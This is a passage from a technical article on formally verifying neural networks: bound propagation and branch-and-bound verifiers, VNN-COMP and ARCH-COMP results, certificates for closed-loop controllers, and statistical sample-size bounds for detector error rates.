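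The next refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes λ. In the small network, setting both slopes to 1 gives a lower bound on the output of 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. Setting both to 0 gives a lower bound of 0, which is the true minimum. The best slopes can't be picked by hand in a large network, so α-CROWN gives every such neuron its own slope and improves them all by gradient ascent, much as training improves weights. This doesn't improve the small network's upper bound of 3, because the upper line has no adjustable slope.

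Branch and bound settles the question by splitting it into cases. If y₁ < 0, the first ReLU is off, so the output is ReLU(y₂), which is at most 2. If y₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU is on, but the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits this case again. If y₂ < 0, the output is y₁, which is at most 2. If y₂ ≥ 0, the output is y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which is also at most 2. The output is below 2.5 in all three cases, which proves the property.

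At worst, the verifier has to split on every neuron and check all 2ⁿ cases for n neurons. With good bounds, it can skip most of them, because it can drop a case as soon as the bound is tight enough to prove the property there. β-CROWN builds the conditions of each case into the bound computation, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle thousands of cases at once. For networks with only a few inputs, verifiers can split the input ranges instead.

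### Results of VNN-COMP 2025

Eight teams entered the 2025 competition, and one withdrew. The organisers ran the other seven teams' verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. They used 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones with fewer votes. A benchmark is a set of related problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and it lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers rescaled the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark got 100.

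α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods described above, won. It scored 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600 on the regular benchmarks, ahead of NeuralSAT (1,430.2), PyRAT (1,228.4), CORA (987.2), NNV (796.4), nnenum (740.3) and SobolBox (593.3). The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
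| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks, synthetic | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Vision transformers, image classification | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| YOLO, object detection | uncertain | 8,112 | 61 | 0 | 11 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
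| VGG-16, image classification | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

"Unsolved" means unsolved within the time limit, which was only 100 seconds per problem for CIFAR-100 and the vision transformers.

VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every VGG-16 problem and failed on more than a third of the transformer ones. The VGG-16 problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, whereas the transformer problems always let all 3,072 values change by up to 1/255. The transformer benchmark also excludes every problem that a simple CROWN-like method could prove or for which an attack found a counterexample. The 62.5% that α,β-CROWN solved is therefore a success rate on hard cases, and it would be higher on randomly chosen images. The 17 proofs about VGG-16 also don't mean that networks of 138 million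 parameters can be verified in general.

The YOLO benchmark is the closest to a pedestrian detector. The organisers' overview lists it with 22,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 inputs, but these figures must be a mistake, because they are almost the same as those of an unrelated benchmark for database software. According to the benchmark's own description, the input is a 52 by 52 pixel image with three colour channels, or 8,112 values. The proposers replaced the main part of the original detector with a much smaller network to make verification easier. The property to be verified is that at least one box still reports the right object with enough confidence. This would protect against a missed pedestrian but not against ghost braking, because it allows any number of false boxes.

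In the traffic sign results, the obstacle was instead the networks' lack of robustness around the nine images that the proposers had picked. α,β-CROWN worked as intended, finding counterexamples to 43 of the 45 properties and proving none.

### What makes a network hard to verify

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the two-level lattice networks have 67 million parameters (many of them zero), but five of the seven verifiers solved all 32 problems. These networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the square of possible inputs into small pieces and bound the output on each piece. With 3,072 inputs, cutting every range in half once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

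ReluSplitter, another of the benchmarks, shows that size doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify, even among networks that compute the same function. Its networks have been rewritten to give the same output for every input but to have more neurons that can be either on or off, which makes the same property harder to prove. α,β-CROWN, which had solved every problem in several other benchmarks, solved 171 of the 220 in this one.

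Depth matters because loose bounds in one layer make the next layer's bounds looser. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this effect when they replaced linear bounds with intervals in some inner layers to save memory. With two layers of 256 neurons, where no replacement was necessary, the lower bound on the output changed by less than a ten-millionth. With four layers it changed by up to 5.6, and with six layers by up to 792. The bounds were still correct, but a bound that is off by 792 is too loose to prove anything useful about a classifier.

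The training method may matter most, because engineers can choose it. Certified training optimizes a network for tight bounds as well as accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

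| Network and radius | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard width, r = 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Larger width, r = 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width, r = 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Larger width, r = 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At the smaller radius, the wider network was slightly more accurate, but the verifier timed out on more than twice as many images, so it proved robustness for fewer of them. At the larger radius, timeouts nearly disappeared, but the networks misclassified more than 40% of images. A pedestrian detector with that error rate would be useless, even if all its correct answers were provably robust. It seems that engineers can make networks of this size verifiable, but so far only by reducing accuracy to a level that few safety-critical applications could accept.

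### The 2026 competition and the memory limit

In July 2026, 11 teams entered 13 verifiers, and the organisers ran them on 3,618 problems from 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, a newcomer that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Anthropic's AI coding agent, Claude Code, came second, followed by PyRAT and NeuralSAT. The VGG-16, vision transformer and YOLO benchmarks moved from the extended to the regular track after at least half of the participants voted for them. A new version of the specification language lets engineers state properties that compare two networks, or two runs of the same network.

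A 2023 estimate put the limit of verification at about 10,000 hidden neurons (those between the input and the output). Vorobyov and Ilyushin have since computed CROWN bounds for a network with 262,144 hidden neurons, all in a single layer. But neuron count is only a rough measure of how hard a network is to verify, since a verifier can fail on a small transformer and succeed on a huge network with two inputs.

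For very wide networks, the practical limit is often the memory of the GPU. The weights of the layer with 262,144 neurons take up about 4 gigabytes, but computing the bounds for 2,048 inputs at once needed almost 27. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of dividing this between two GPUs:

- They split the whole computation, which halved the peak memory on each GPU. In deeper networks this forced them to use intervals in some inner layers, with the large errors described above.
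- They split only the storage of the weights, and each GPU fetched the full weights of a layer just before using them. The bounds were identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on wide networks.

They also used the second method to complete a proof for the larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks from the competition. However, they found that the adjustable slopes take up most of the memory during branch and bound, and neither method addresses that. Adding GPUs therefore helps least at this stage, even though this is where hard problems need them most.

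Bensalem and colleagues claimed in 2023 that exact verification doesn't scale to industrial networks. That mostly still holds, although verifiers can now settle some properties of very large networks. To verify object detection under changes to the whole image, they still need a detector made smaller for the purpose.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models and many vision systems, are hard to verify because their attention layers multiply computed values by each other. In an ordinary layer, a verifier multiplies an uncertain value by a known weight, but in an attention layer both factors are uncertain, and no single linear function fits their product well.

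Suppose q and k both lie between −1 and 1. One valid upper bound on the product qk is 1 + q − k. It is exact at q = k = 1, but at q = 1 and k = −1 it gives 3, while the product is −1. A second valid bound, 1 − q + k, is exact at that point but gives 3 at q = −1 and k = 1, where the product is again −1. The smaller of the two bounds is exact at all four corners, but it is not a linear function. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) write the smaller of two numbers a and b as a − ReLU(a − b), which lets them reuse the methods for bounding ReLUs, including the adjustable slopes. They tested this on 1,400 problems with ten small models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. On most problems, their bounds were tighter than those of the best earlier method but took longer to compute.

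In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certified properties of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The properties cover its final outputs and how its attention behaves, for example that a certain part of the model always attends most to the same word. The certificates allow small changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. These changes were typically 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other word or word fragment, so the certificates do not cover replacing even one word. Certificates that span several layers also depend on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They call all their certificates sound, and a search for counterexamples in 450 cases found none, but a bound that rests on a sampled estimate isn't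 strictly a deterministic guarantee. On the next larger model, with 355 million parameters, the method took about 2,700 seconds per sample and certified 41% of cases, although attacks had failed in 91%.

Long inputs are hard to verify because most verifiers need more time for every additional word. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, study models that read a text word by word and keep a memory of fixed size. For some of these, including the Mamba architecture, they derived certificates that hold for certain texts of any length, and the computation needed doesn't grow with the length. This works because each memory value in these models shrinks by its own factor at every step, without mixing with the others. If the values mix, the intervals used to bound them can become too wide to be useful. In one example, the true values stay small, but the intervals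 around them grow by 20% at every step. Keeping the certificates during training also reduced accuracy. Small models of one type kept them with over 80% accuracy, while Mamba's accuracy fell below 78% in two of three training runs.

None of this comes close to verifying a current language model on everything a user might type. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten fragments, and a verifier that can only query the model would have to try all of them in the worst case. The paper proposes approximating the model with a weighted automaton, a much simpler kind of machine that existing tools can analyse, but it works this out only for a single-layer transformer.

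In the meantime, it is possible to verify a small network that takes a large model's output as its input, as one of the competition's benchmarks shows. The large model turns a sentence into 30 numbers, and the small network, with about 4,000 parameters, uses them to decide, for instance, whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems about the small network. The proofs don't cover the large model, which could turn a rephrased question into numbers outside the verified range.

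### Can the verifiers themselves be trusted?

A counterexample is easy to check, but a proof may consist of billions of calculations that nobody inspects, and verifiers can have bugs. To find such bugs, the α,β-CROWN team built a benchmark of 50 false properties with counterexamples that standard attacks are likely to miss. In 2025, NeuralSAT wrongly reported proofs of 12 of these properties, and CORA of 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team had designed the test. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported proofs of 190 of the 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the same 200, so at least 19 properties were both "proved" and refuted. This conflict may arise because NNV includes a sampling method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

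The scoring that decided the 2025 ranking did not penalise any of these answers. It accepted a counterexample only if the organisers' computer reproduced the violation exactly. The organisers also scored the competition a second time with a tolerance of one in a million. Under that scoring, SobolBox gave 437 wrong answers, CORA 20, NNV 19, NeuralSAT 17 and PyRAT 2, while α,β-CROWN and nnenum gave none. SobolBox's developer describes its proofs as unsound. Most of the wrong answers from CORA and NeuralSAT came from properties designed to trap verifiers, so the counts don't measure how often an ordinary proof is wrong. But they are a good reason not to base a safety claim on a single verifier's result.

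The organisers needed a tolerance because computers round numbers. Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a real network runs with limited precision, and its output can depend on the hardware. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers changed the rules for 2026 so that a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the verifier still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer overturns another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the reference computer also rounds.

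PyRAT's bounds allow for rounding errors when the tool runs on an ordinary processor. Xie and Alanwar rechecked most of their certificates with all rounding done in the conservative direction, but they state that the certificates apply to the network in exact arithmetic, not to a lower-precision deployed version. A car manufacturer would therefore have to verify the network as it runs on the car's chip, or show that the rounding there cannot change the result.

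Proof checking is probably the best remedy for bugs in verifiers. The verifier outputs its proof in a standard form, and a much smaller program, which people can inspect or even verify, checks every step. Several research groups have built verifiers that produce such proofs, and Kaulen and colleagues list requiring them in the competition as a longer-term goal. Proof checking would also settle most doubts about a verifier like Vibecheck, because nobody would need to trust its AI-written code if an independent program had checked its proofs.

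### Small changes and real pedestrians

A robustness proof covers only small changes to the particular images chosen for verification. If a pedestrian stands a metre further to the left or wears a different coat, thousands of pixel values change by far more than 1/255, and the proof no longer applies. Even if engineers proved robustness around every image in their test set, they would have no guarantee that the network would recognise the next person who crosses the road.

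The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether networks are robust to a more natural change, in which a camera pointed at an object in a room moves or turns slightly. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems, proving the property in 94 of them. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. A camera that takes ten images a second on a car travelling at 70 km/h moves 1.9 metres between images, almost 200,000 times as far.

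Another approach is to describe the images with a generator, a second network that draws an image from a few numbers. In one benchmark, the generator draws the view from a car following another vehicle. One input sets the distance to that vehicle, and four more control the surroundings. The property to prove is that the network being verified estimates the distance correctly from the image. With only five inputs to vary, α,β-CROWN settled all 21 problems, proving 9 properties and refuting 12, although one of the networks had 68 million parameters. Such a proof can cover images that differ by much more than 1/255 per pixel, including views at different distances. But it applies only to images the generator can draw, so it still doesn't cover a pedestrian in clothes the generator never learned to draw.

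## Can a proof cover the network and the machine it controls together?

A proof that a network estimates one distance correctly leaves open what the car does next. In use, the network is part of a control loop. It reads the state of the machine, such as a car's position and speed, and outputs an action, such as an acceleration. The physics then moves the machine to a new state, the network reads that state, and the cycle repeats. If π is the network and f describes how the machine moves during one cycle, then

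xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ))

Each action affects every later input, so a small error can grow over many cycles, or later actions can correct it. A proof about the loop has to account for both.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical problem. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets a car's acceleration ten times a second. The car is travelling at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind another car, when the car in front starts to brake. The task is to prove that for the next five seconds, the gap never falls below 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds. The proof must cover the whole range of starting states, whereas a simulation can check only one at a time.

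### Following the set of possible states

The most direct method computes the reachable set, which contains every state the system can reach from the given starting states within a given time. A tool takes the starting states, computes where one cycle can take them, and uses the result as the starting set for the next cycle. The cruise-control problem needs 50 cycles. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the tool has proved the property.

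Computing these sets exactly is intractable for nonlinear physics and neural networks, so the tools compute larger sets that are certain to contain them. In each cycle, a tool bounds the network's possible actions on the current set, usually by bound propagation. It then bounds the motion these actions can cause and encloses the result in a shape simple enough to store. Each of these steps can add states the machine could never reach, and the next cycle starts from those states too.

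Suppose a car is at most 1 metre from the centre of its lane, and in every cycle the network steers it halfway back. If the tool records only that the position lies in [−1, 1] and the correction in [−0.5, 0.5], its calculation includes a car at the right edge that steers further right. The computed range grows to [−1.5, 1.5] when it should shrink to [−0.5, 0.5]. After ten cycles, the computed range extends 58 metres from the centre, while the real car is within a millimetre of the centre.

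Errors also build up when a tool tracks this link between position and correction but stores each set as an upright box, a problem called the wrapping effect. If the motion turns a square set by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the square. After ten such cycles, the box is 32 times as wide as the original square, although the true set has only turned.

The tools reduce both errors by describing the set of possible states more precisely than a box does. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, shapes that can turn and bend with the set. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models, which express the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error interval. A tool can also cut the starting set into pieces and follow each one separately, which takes more computation.

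### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition that compares such tools without ranking them. In 2026, four tools ran on 12 benchmarks. The controllers were small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The table shows some of the results that Sasaki and colleagues report. A dash means the tool has no result.

| Benchmark | State variables | Cycles | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
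| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s | proved, 0.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | undecided | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | undecided | – | undecided | – |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | undecided | – | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved | – |
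| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s | proved, 33 s |

The two navigation controllers, one standard and one robust, steer a robot around an obstacle and have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The developers computed each training update for the robust controller from a set of states around the current one instead of a single state. This made CORA's proof about 180 times faster than for the standard controller. CROWN-Reach had to cut the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard controller and only 25 for the robust one.

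The quadrotor's network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and must bring the aircraft to a set altitude and hold it there. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces to prove that it does. JuliaReach proved it only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide, although the controller appeared to work for the full ranges in simulation.

In the docking problem, a spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that falls as it approaches its target. CORA's reachable set grew uncontrollably over the 40 cycles, although its simulations looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. The narrow margin at the start probably matters too. At the corner of the starting set nearest the target, the highest starting speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so overestimating the speed by 2% is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach proved the same property after its developers halved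 the range of starting velocities.

The cart-pole controller balances a pole on a moving cart and acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds takes 500 cycles. A tool's errors may be acceptable over 50 cycles but far too large over 500. CORA succeeded only after its developers reduced each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which left less than 3% of the original volume of starting states.

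The tools can also prove that a controller fails. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found a starting state from which the controller of a simple airplane model violates its specification, and JuliaReach needed only seven cycles to show it. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, and the main progress was in JuliaReach's speed.

### Treating the whole loop as one network

Network verifiers can handle far more neurons than these tools, which is a reason to try them on the entire loop. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) enclose the physics between linear bounds, much as a verifier encloses a ReLU between two lines, and then chain together one copy of the network and the physics for each cycle. Bounds can pass through the whole chain at once, which preserves the link between a state and the action it causes.

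Where the bounds are too loose, the CLIPPER algorithm uses branch and bound. Besides splitting neurons, it can split the range of a state variable at any cycle. With the same number of pieces, splitting at later cycles made the volume of the final reachable set 27 to 40% smaller than splitting only the starting set did, but took 15 to 25% longer.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 competition, with the physics modeled in discrete steps. Four of the specifications were false, and on those they compared only how well the tools computed reachable sets. CLIPPER produced a proof or a reachable set for 10 of the 12 problems, CORA for 8, immrax for 7, and each of the other three tools for 4. CLIPPER handled the 12-variable airplane in 15 seconds, while CORA failed on it. But CORA was faster on three problems with turning vehicles, in one case taking 7 seconds while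 CLIPPER took 106. CLIPPER stores its sets as boxes aligned with the coordinate axes, so it is subject to the wrapping effect when a vehicle turns. No tool solved the discrete versions of the quadrotor and docking problems.

### Guarantees without a time limit

A proof that covers only the next five seconds is of limited use to a driver. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that the safety of cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip. Computing the reachable set further ahead doesn't solve this, because the errors keep growing. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) write in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that reachability tools rarely get beyond a few hundred steps.

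A barrier certificate removes the need to follow the state. It is a function h of the state that meets three conditions, where F is the machine's rate of change and α is a positive constant.

- h(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state x
- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x
- ∇h(x) · F(x, π(x)) ≥ −α·h(x) for every x with h(x) ≥ 0

The left side of the third condition is the rate at which h changes as the machine moves. The condition allows h to fall, but the maximum rate of fall shrinks as h nears zero. So h at time t is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which is never negative. The machine therefore never reaches an unsafe state, because h is negative in all of them.

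Suppose a car must stay at least 10 metres behind another, and the network directly sets the speed v at which the gap closes. With h = gap − 10, the third condition becomes v ≤ α·(gap − 10). If α is 0.5 per second, the car may close in at up to 10 metres per second when the gap is 30 metres, but at only 1 metre per second when the gap is 12 metres. A real car can't change its speed instantly, so its h must also include the braking distance.

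A Lyapunov function V can show that the machine also settles at a target state. V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and every cycle must reduce it by at least a fixed proportion κ:

V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

With κ = 0.1, V falls to about half a percent of its starting value in 50 cycles. The condition usually holds only near the target, so the proof must also show that the state stays in the region where it holds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier α,β-CROWN can check both. For every state in a box, the verifier must prove that either V is at least some threshold ρ, or V shrinks as required and the next state is still in the box. Any state in the box with V below ρ then leads to another such state, for as long as the system runs. The verifier examines only one cycle, so no error builds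 up.

The hard part is finding h or V. Researchers increasingly train a second network as this function, but they must then prove that it meets the conditions at every relevant state. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods for safe controllers with neural barriers assume full knowledge of the system and rely on solvers that scale poorly to deep networks. ReLU networks raise a further problem because they have kinks where the gradient ∇h doesn't exist. According to *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025), the step that took the most computation in an earlier method was listing every combination of linear pieces that meets the boundary h = 0.

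*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) avoids the separate check by training on whole sets of states, so the certificate is valid once training converges. But the networks in its comparison of architectures have at most ten neurons per layer.

### Proving a safe envelope first

For some machines, engineers already know which actions are safe, so nobody needs to learn a certificate. Teuber and colleagues use this knowledge in two steps. First, they prove that a control envelope, a rule defining which actions are allowed in each state, keeps the system safe forever. Their envelope for cruise control always allows full braking but allows other accelerations only when the gap and closing speed meet certain conditions. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with continuous physics. It also provides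 an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves while it obeys the envelope.

The second step is to check that

for every x in the invariant, the envelope allows π(x) in x

This property concerns only the network, so a network verifier can check it without simulating any physics. If the property holds, the first action is allowed, so the next state is also in the invariant, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. The perception contracts of Miao and colleagues divide the proof in a similar way, but here a verifier can prove the network's part. In the cruise-control experiments, the verifier took between 47 and 300 seconds to prove the property or find every region where it fails.

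Teuber and colleagues also applied the method to networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network has 270 ReLU neurons and recommends a vertical manoeuvre, such as "do not climb", based on the relative height, the aircraft's own climb rate and the time until the two aircraft meet. The previous recommendation determines which network is used. A near mid-air collision occurs when the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

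For an intruder in level flight, Teuber and colleagues proved two of the eight cases safe, the ones where the previous recommendation was "do not climb" or "do not descend". Each proof took about 20 minutes. In the other six cases, they found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network recommends a climb and then reverses the recommendation, and a near collision follows six seconds later. When the intruder could also climb or descend, even the two safe cases had counterexamples. They did not analyse the "clear of conflict" output, which gives the pilot no instruction.

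The competition includes a similar collision-avoidance problem with smaller networks. Its tools usually took less than half a second, but they covered only ten seconds and starting heights within a range of four feet. Teuber and colleagues covered 8,000 feet in either direction with no limit on the number of further recommendations, so an analysis time of up to five and a half hours seems reasonable.

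### A proof about drug doses

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division for a medical device. A network sets a dose of the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours. The drug can damage the kidneys if the dose is too high and may fail to treat the infection if it is too low. The network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and its inputs are the drug concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The goal is to prove that the concentration never exceeds a limit C_safe, however many doses the patient receives.

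The concentration from a single dose rises to a peak and then falls. With the example constants in Daggitt and colleagues' account of the same case study, the peak is about 0.32 times the dose divided by the blood volume V. If c is the current concentration, the network must satisfy

c + 0.32 · dose / V ≤ C_safe

Sirman and colleagues assume that doses are far enough apart for each to peak before the next. The concentration from earlier doses is therefore falling when a new dose arrives, so the total never exceeds the concentration at that moment plus the new dose's peak. The inequality keeps this sum within the limit, and the same argument applies to the next dose. Rocq, a proof checker, confirmed this argument for any number of doses. Marabou, a network verifier, proved the inequality for the network. The Rocq proof takes Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate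 the whole proof.

The theorem also has a gap, because its total counts only the drug that the controller has given. Any drug already in the blood affects the first dose but is missing from the total. The same argument would cover this drug if its concentration were already falling. More seriously, the theorem rules out only overdoses. A network that gave almost no antibiotic would satisfy it, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.

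### What the proofs assume

All these proofs assume that the equations describe the real machine. In the competition's pendulum problem, the result changes with the treatment of time, even though the controller and the pendulum stay the same. In the standard version, the controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its output constant in between, and three tools proved the specification. The fourth, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously, and it found a violation. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, had already reported conflicting results on this problem for the same reason. The specification also fails in Akinwande and colleagues' version, where the physics advances in discrete steps.

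Other simplifications exclude real situations. In Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control model, the car in front drives at constant speed, so the proof doesn't apply if that car brakes. Sirman and colleagues treat the body as a single well-mixed volume, although more accurate models of vancomycin use several. If the drug behaves differently in a patient than in the model, its concentration could exceed the limit even though the proof is correct.

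The proofs also need a limit on disturbances and an accurate measurement of the state, or at least a known limit on the measurement error. Daggitt and colleagues give an example that makes both limits explicit. They prove that a car in a crosswind never leaves the road if the wind speed changes by at most 1 unit per cycle and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The network receives the current sensor reading s₁ and the previous one s₀, and its steering command must differ from s₀ − 2s₁ by less than 1.25. Substituting this into their equations makes the earlier positions and speeds cancel, which leaves

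next position = a + w + e₀ − 2e₁

Here, a is the network's deviation from s₀ − 2s₁, w is the change in the wind, and e₀ and e₁ are the errors in the two readings. The car's distance from the centre of the road is therefore always less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 3.

If the wind can change by 1.5 units, the bound rises to 3.5, and if the sensor can be off by 0.5, it rises to 3.75. On a road that extends only 3 units to each side, the proof would fail in both cases, though the car might still stay on the road. An error in the physics is more serious. If a slippery road halves the effect of each steering command, the earlier positions no longer cancel, and this formula gives no bound.

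Limits on disturbances matter even when a controller performs well in tests. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in random wind. It performed very well on average, but verification showed it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because of unlikely gusts. A Lyapunov proof can allow for disturbances up to a stated size. If each disturbance adds at most d to the Lyapunov function V, the state stays in the region V ≤ ρ as long as d is at most κρ, because the loop reduces V by at least κρ at the boundary. A larger disturbance can push the state out of the region, and the proof doesn't cover what happens next.

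The effect of a measurement error depends on the system. If a laboratory underestimates the vancomycin concentration by some amount, the true concentration can exceed C_safe by up to that amount. The problem is worse for a car with a camera, because the car gets part of its state from the pedestrian detector. When the detector misses somebody, that person's position is missing from the state, and no limit on the size of sensor errors accounts for the omission.

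## What can be guaranteed from samples, and how many are needed?

Testers can still bound how often a detector misses a pedestrian altogether. They draw images at random from the operational profile, run the detector on each one and compare the output with a correct label. Each image is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with an unknown probability err. The number of tosses needed to estimate err to a given precision doesn't depend on how the coin was made, so a network with more parameters doesn't need more test images, although it takes longer to process each one.

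### Two sample sizes

Suppose the testers draw n images independently and the detector is wrong on a proportion p of them. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that p is far from err:

P(|p − err| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·e^(−2nε²)

In this formula, ε is the margin of error around p, not an upper bound on err itself. The right side is at most δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this gives 7.60/0.0002, or about 38,000 images. If the detector is wrong on 2.9% of them, the testers can report that err lies between 1.9% and 3.9%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

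Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples than necessary when errors are rare, because it has to hold for every value of err, including 50%, where test results vary most. The Chernoff bound measures the deviation relative to err. *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025) calls this bound especially prominent in statistical verification. If a detector errs on one image in 10,000, the Chernoff bound guarantees that a test of about 553,000 images will show more than half the expected number of errors with probability at least 0.999. Getting the same guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality takes 1.4 billion images.

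Far fewer images are enough if the detector makes no errors in the test. If err were greater than ε, the chance of n correct outputs in a row would be less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. The testers choose n so that this chance is at most δ:

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε))

Here ε is again the upper bound on err. The table shows the result for δ = 0.001 and the time people would need to label the images at ten seconds each.

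| Bound ε on the error rate | Images without an error | Labelling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻² | 688 | 2 hours |
| 10⁻³ | 6,905 | 19 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | 69,075 | 190 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 million | 19,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.9 billion | 19 million hours |

For small ε, n is close to ln(1/δ)/ε. Dividing ε by 1,000 therefore multiplies the sample size by 1,000, whereas dividing δ by 1,000 only doubles it, from 688 to 1,375 images for ε = 0.01. The limit of about 3 × 10⁻¹² per image, implied by a target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, would require about 2.5 trillion images. Samples can support a claim that a detector errs on at most one image in 1,000 or 10,000, but they can't directly support the much lower failure rates that standards require of whole systems. Counting kilometres on the road instead of images has the same problem.

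The figure of 688 images also assumes that the detector makes no errors in the test. To allow for one error and still claim ε = 0.01 with δ = 0.001, the testers need 920 images. They have to choose the number before testing. If they plan for 688 images and extend the test only after seeing an error, a detector with an error rate above ε gets a second chance to pass, and the real probability of a false bound exceeds δ.

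### What the confidence 1 − δ means

The confidence describes the test method, which produces a false bound in at most a proportion δ of campaigns. A confidence of 99.9% therefore doesn't imply a 99.9% probability that this particular detector meets the bound.

Suppose an authority tests a million detectors on 688 images each and accepts those that make no errors. Of these million, 1,000 are good, with an error rate of 0.5%, and the rest are bad, with an error rate of 1.1%. A good detector has a 3.2% chance of passing, and a bad one has a 0.05% chance. About 32 good detectors and 495 bad ones pass, so 94% of the accepted detectors violate the 1% bound.

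The method's guarantee held, since it produced a false bound for only 495 of a million detectors. But the authority couldn't say how likely an accepted detector is to be good without knowing how common good detectors were before the test, which is called the prior in Bayesian statistics.

### Turning past errors into a safety margin

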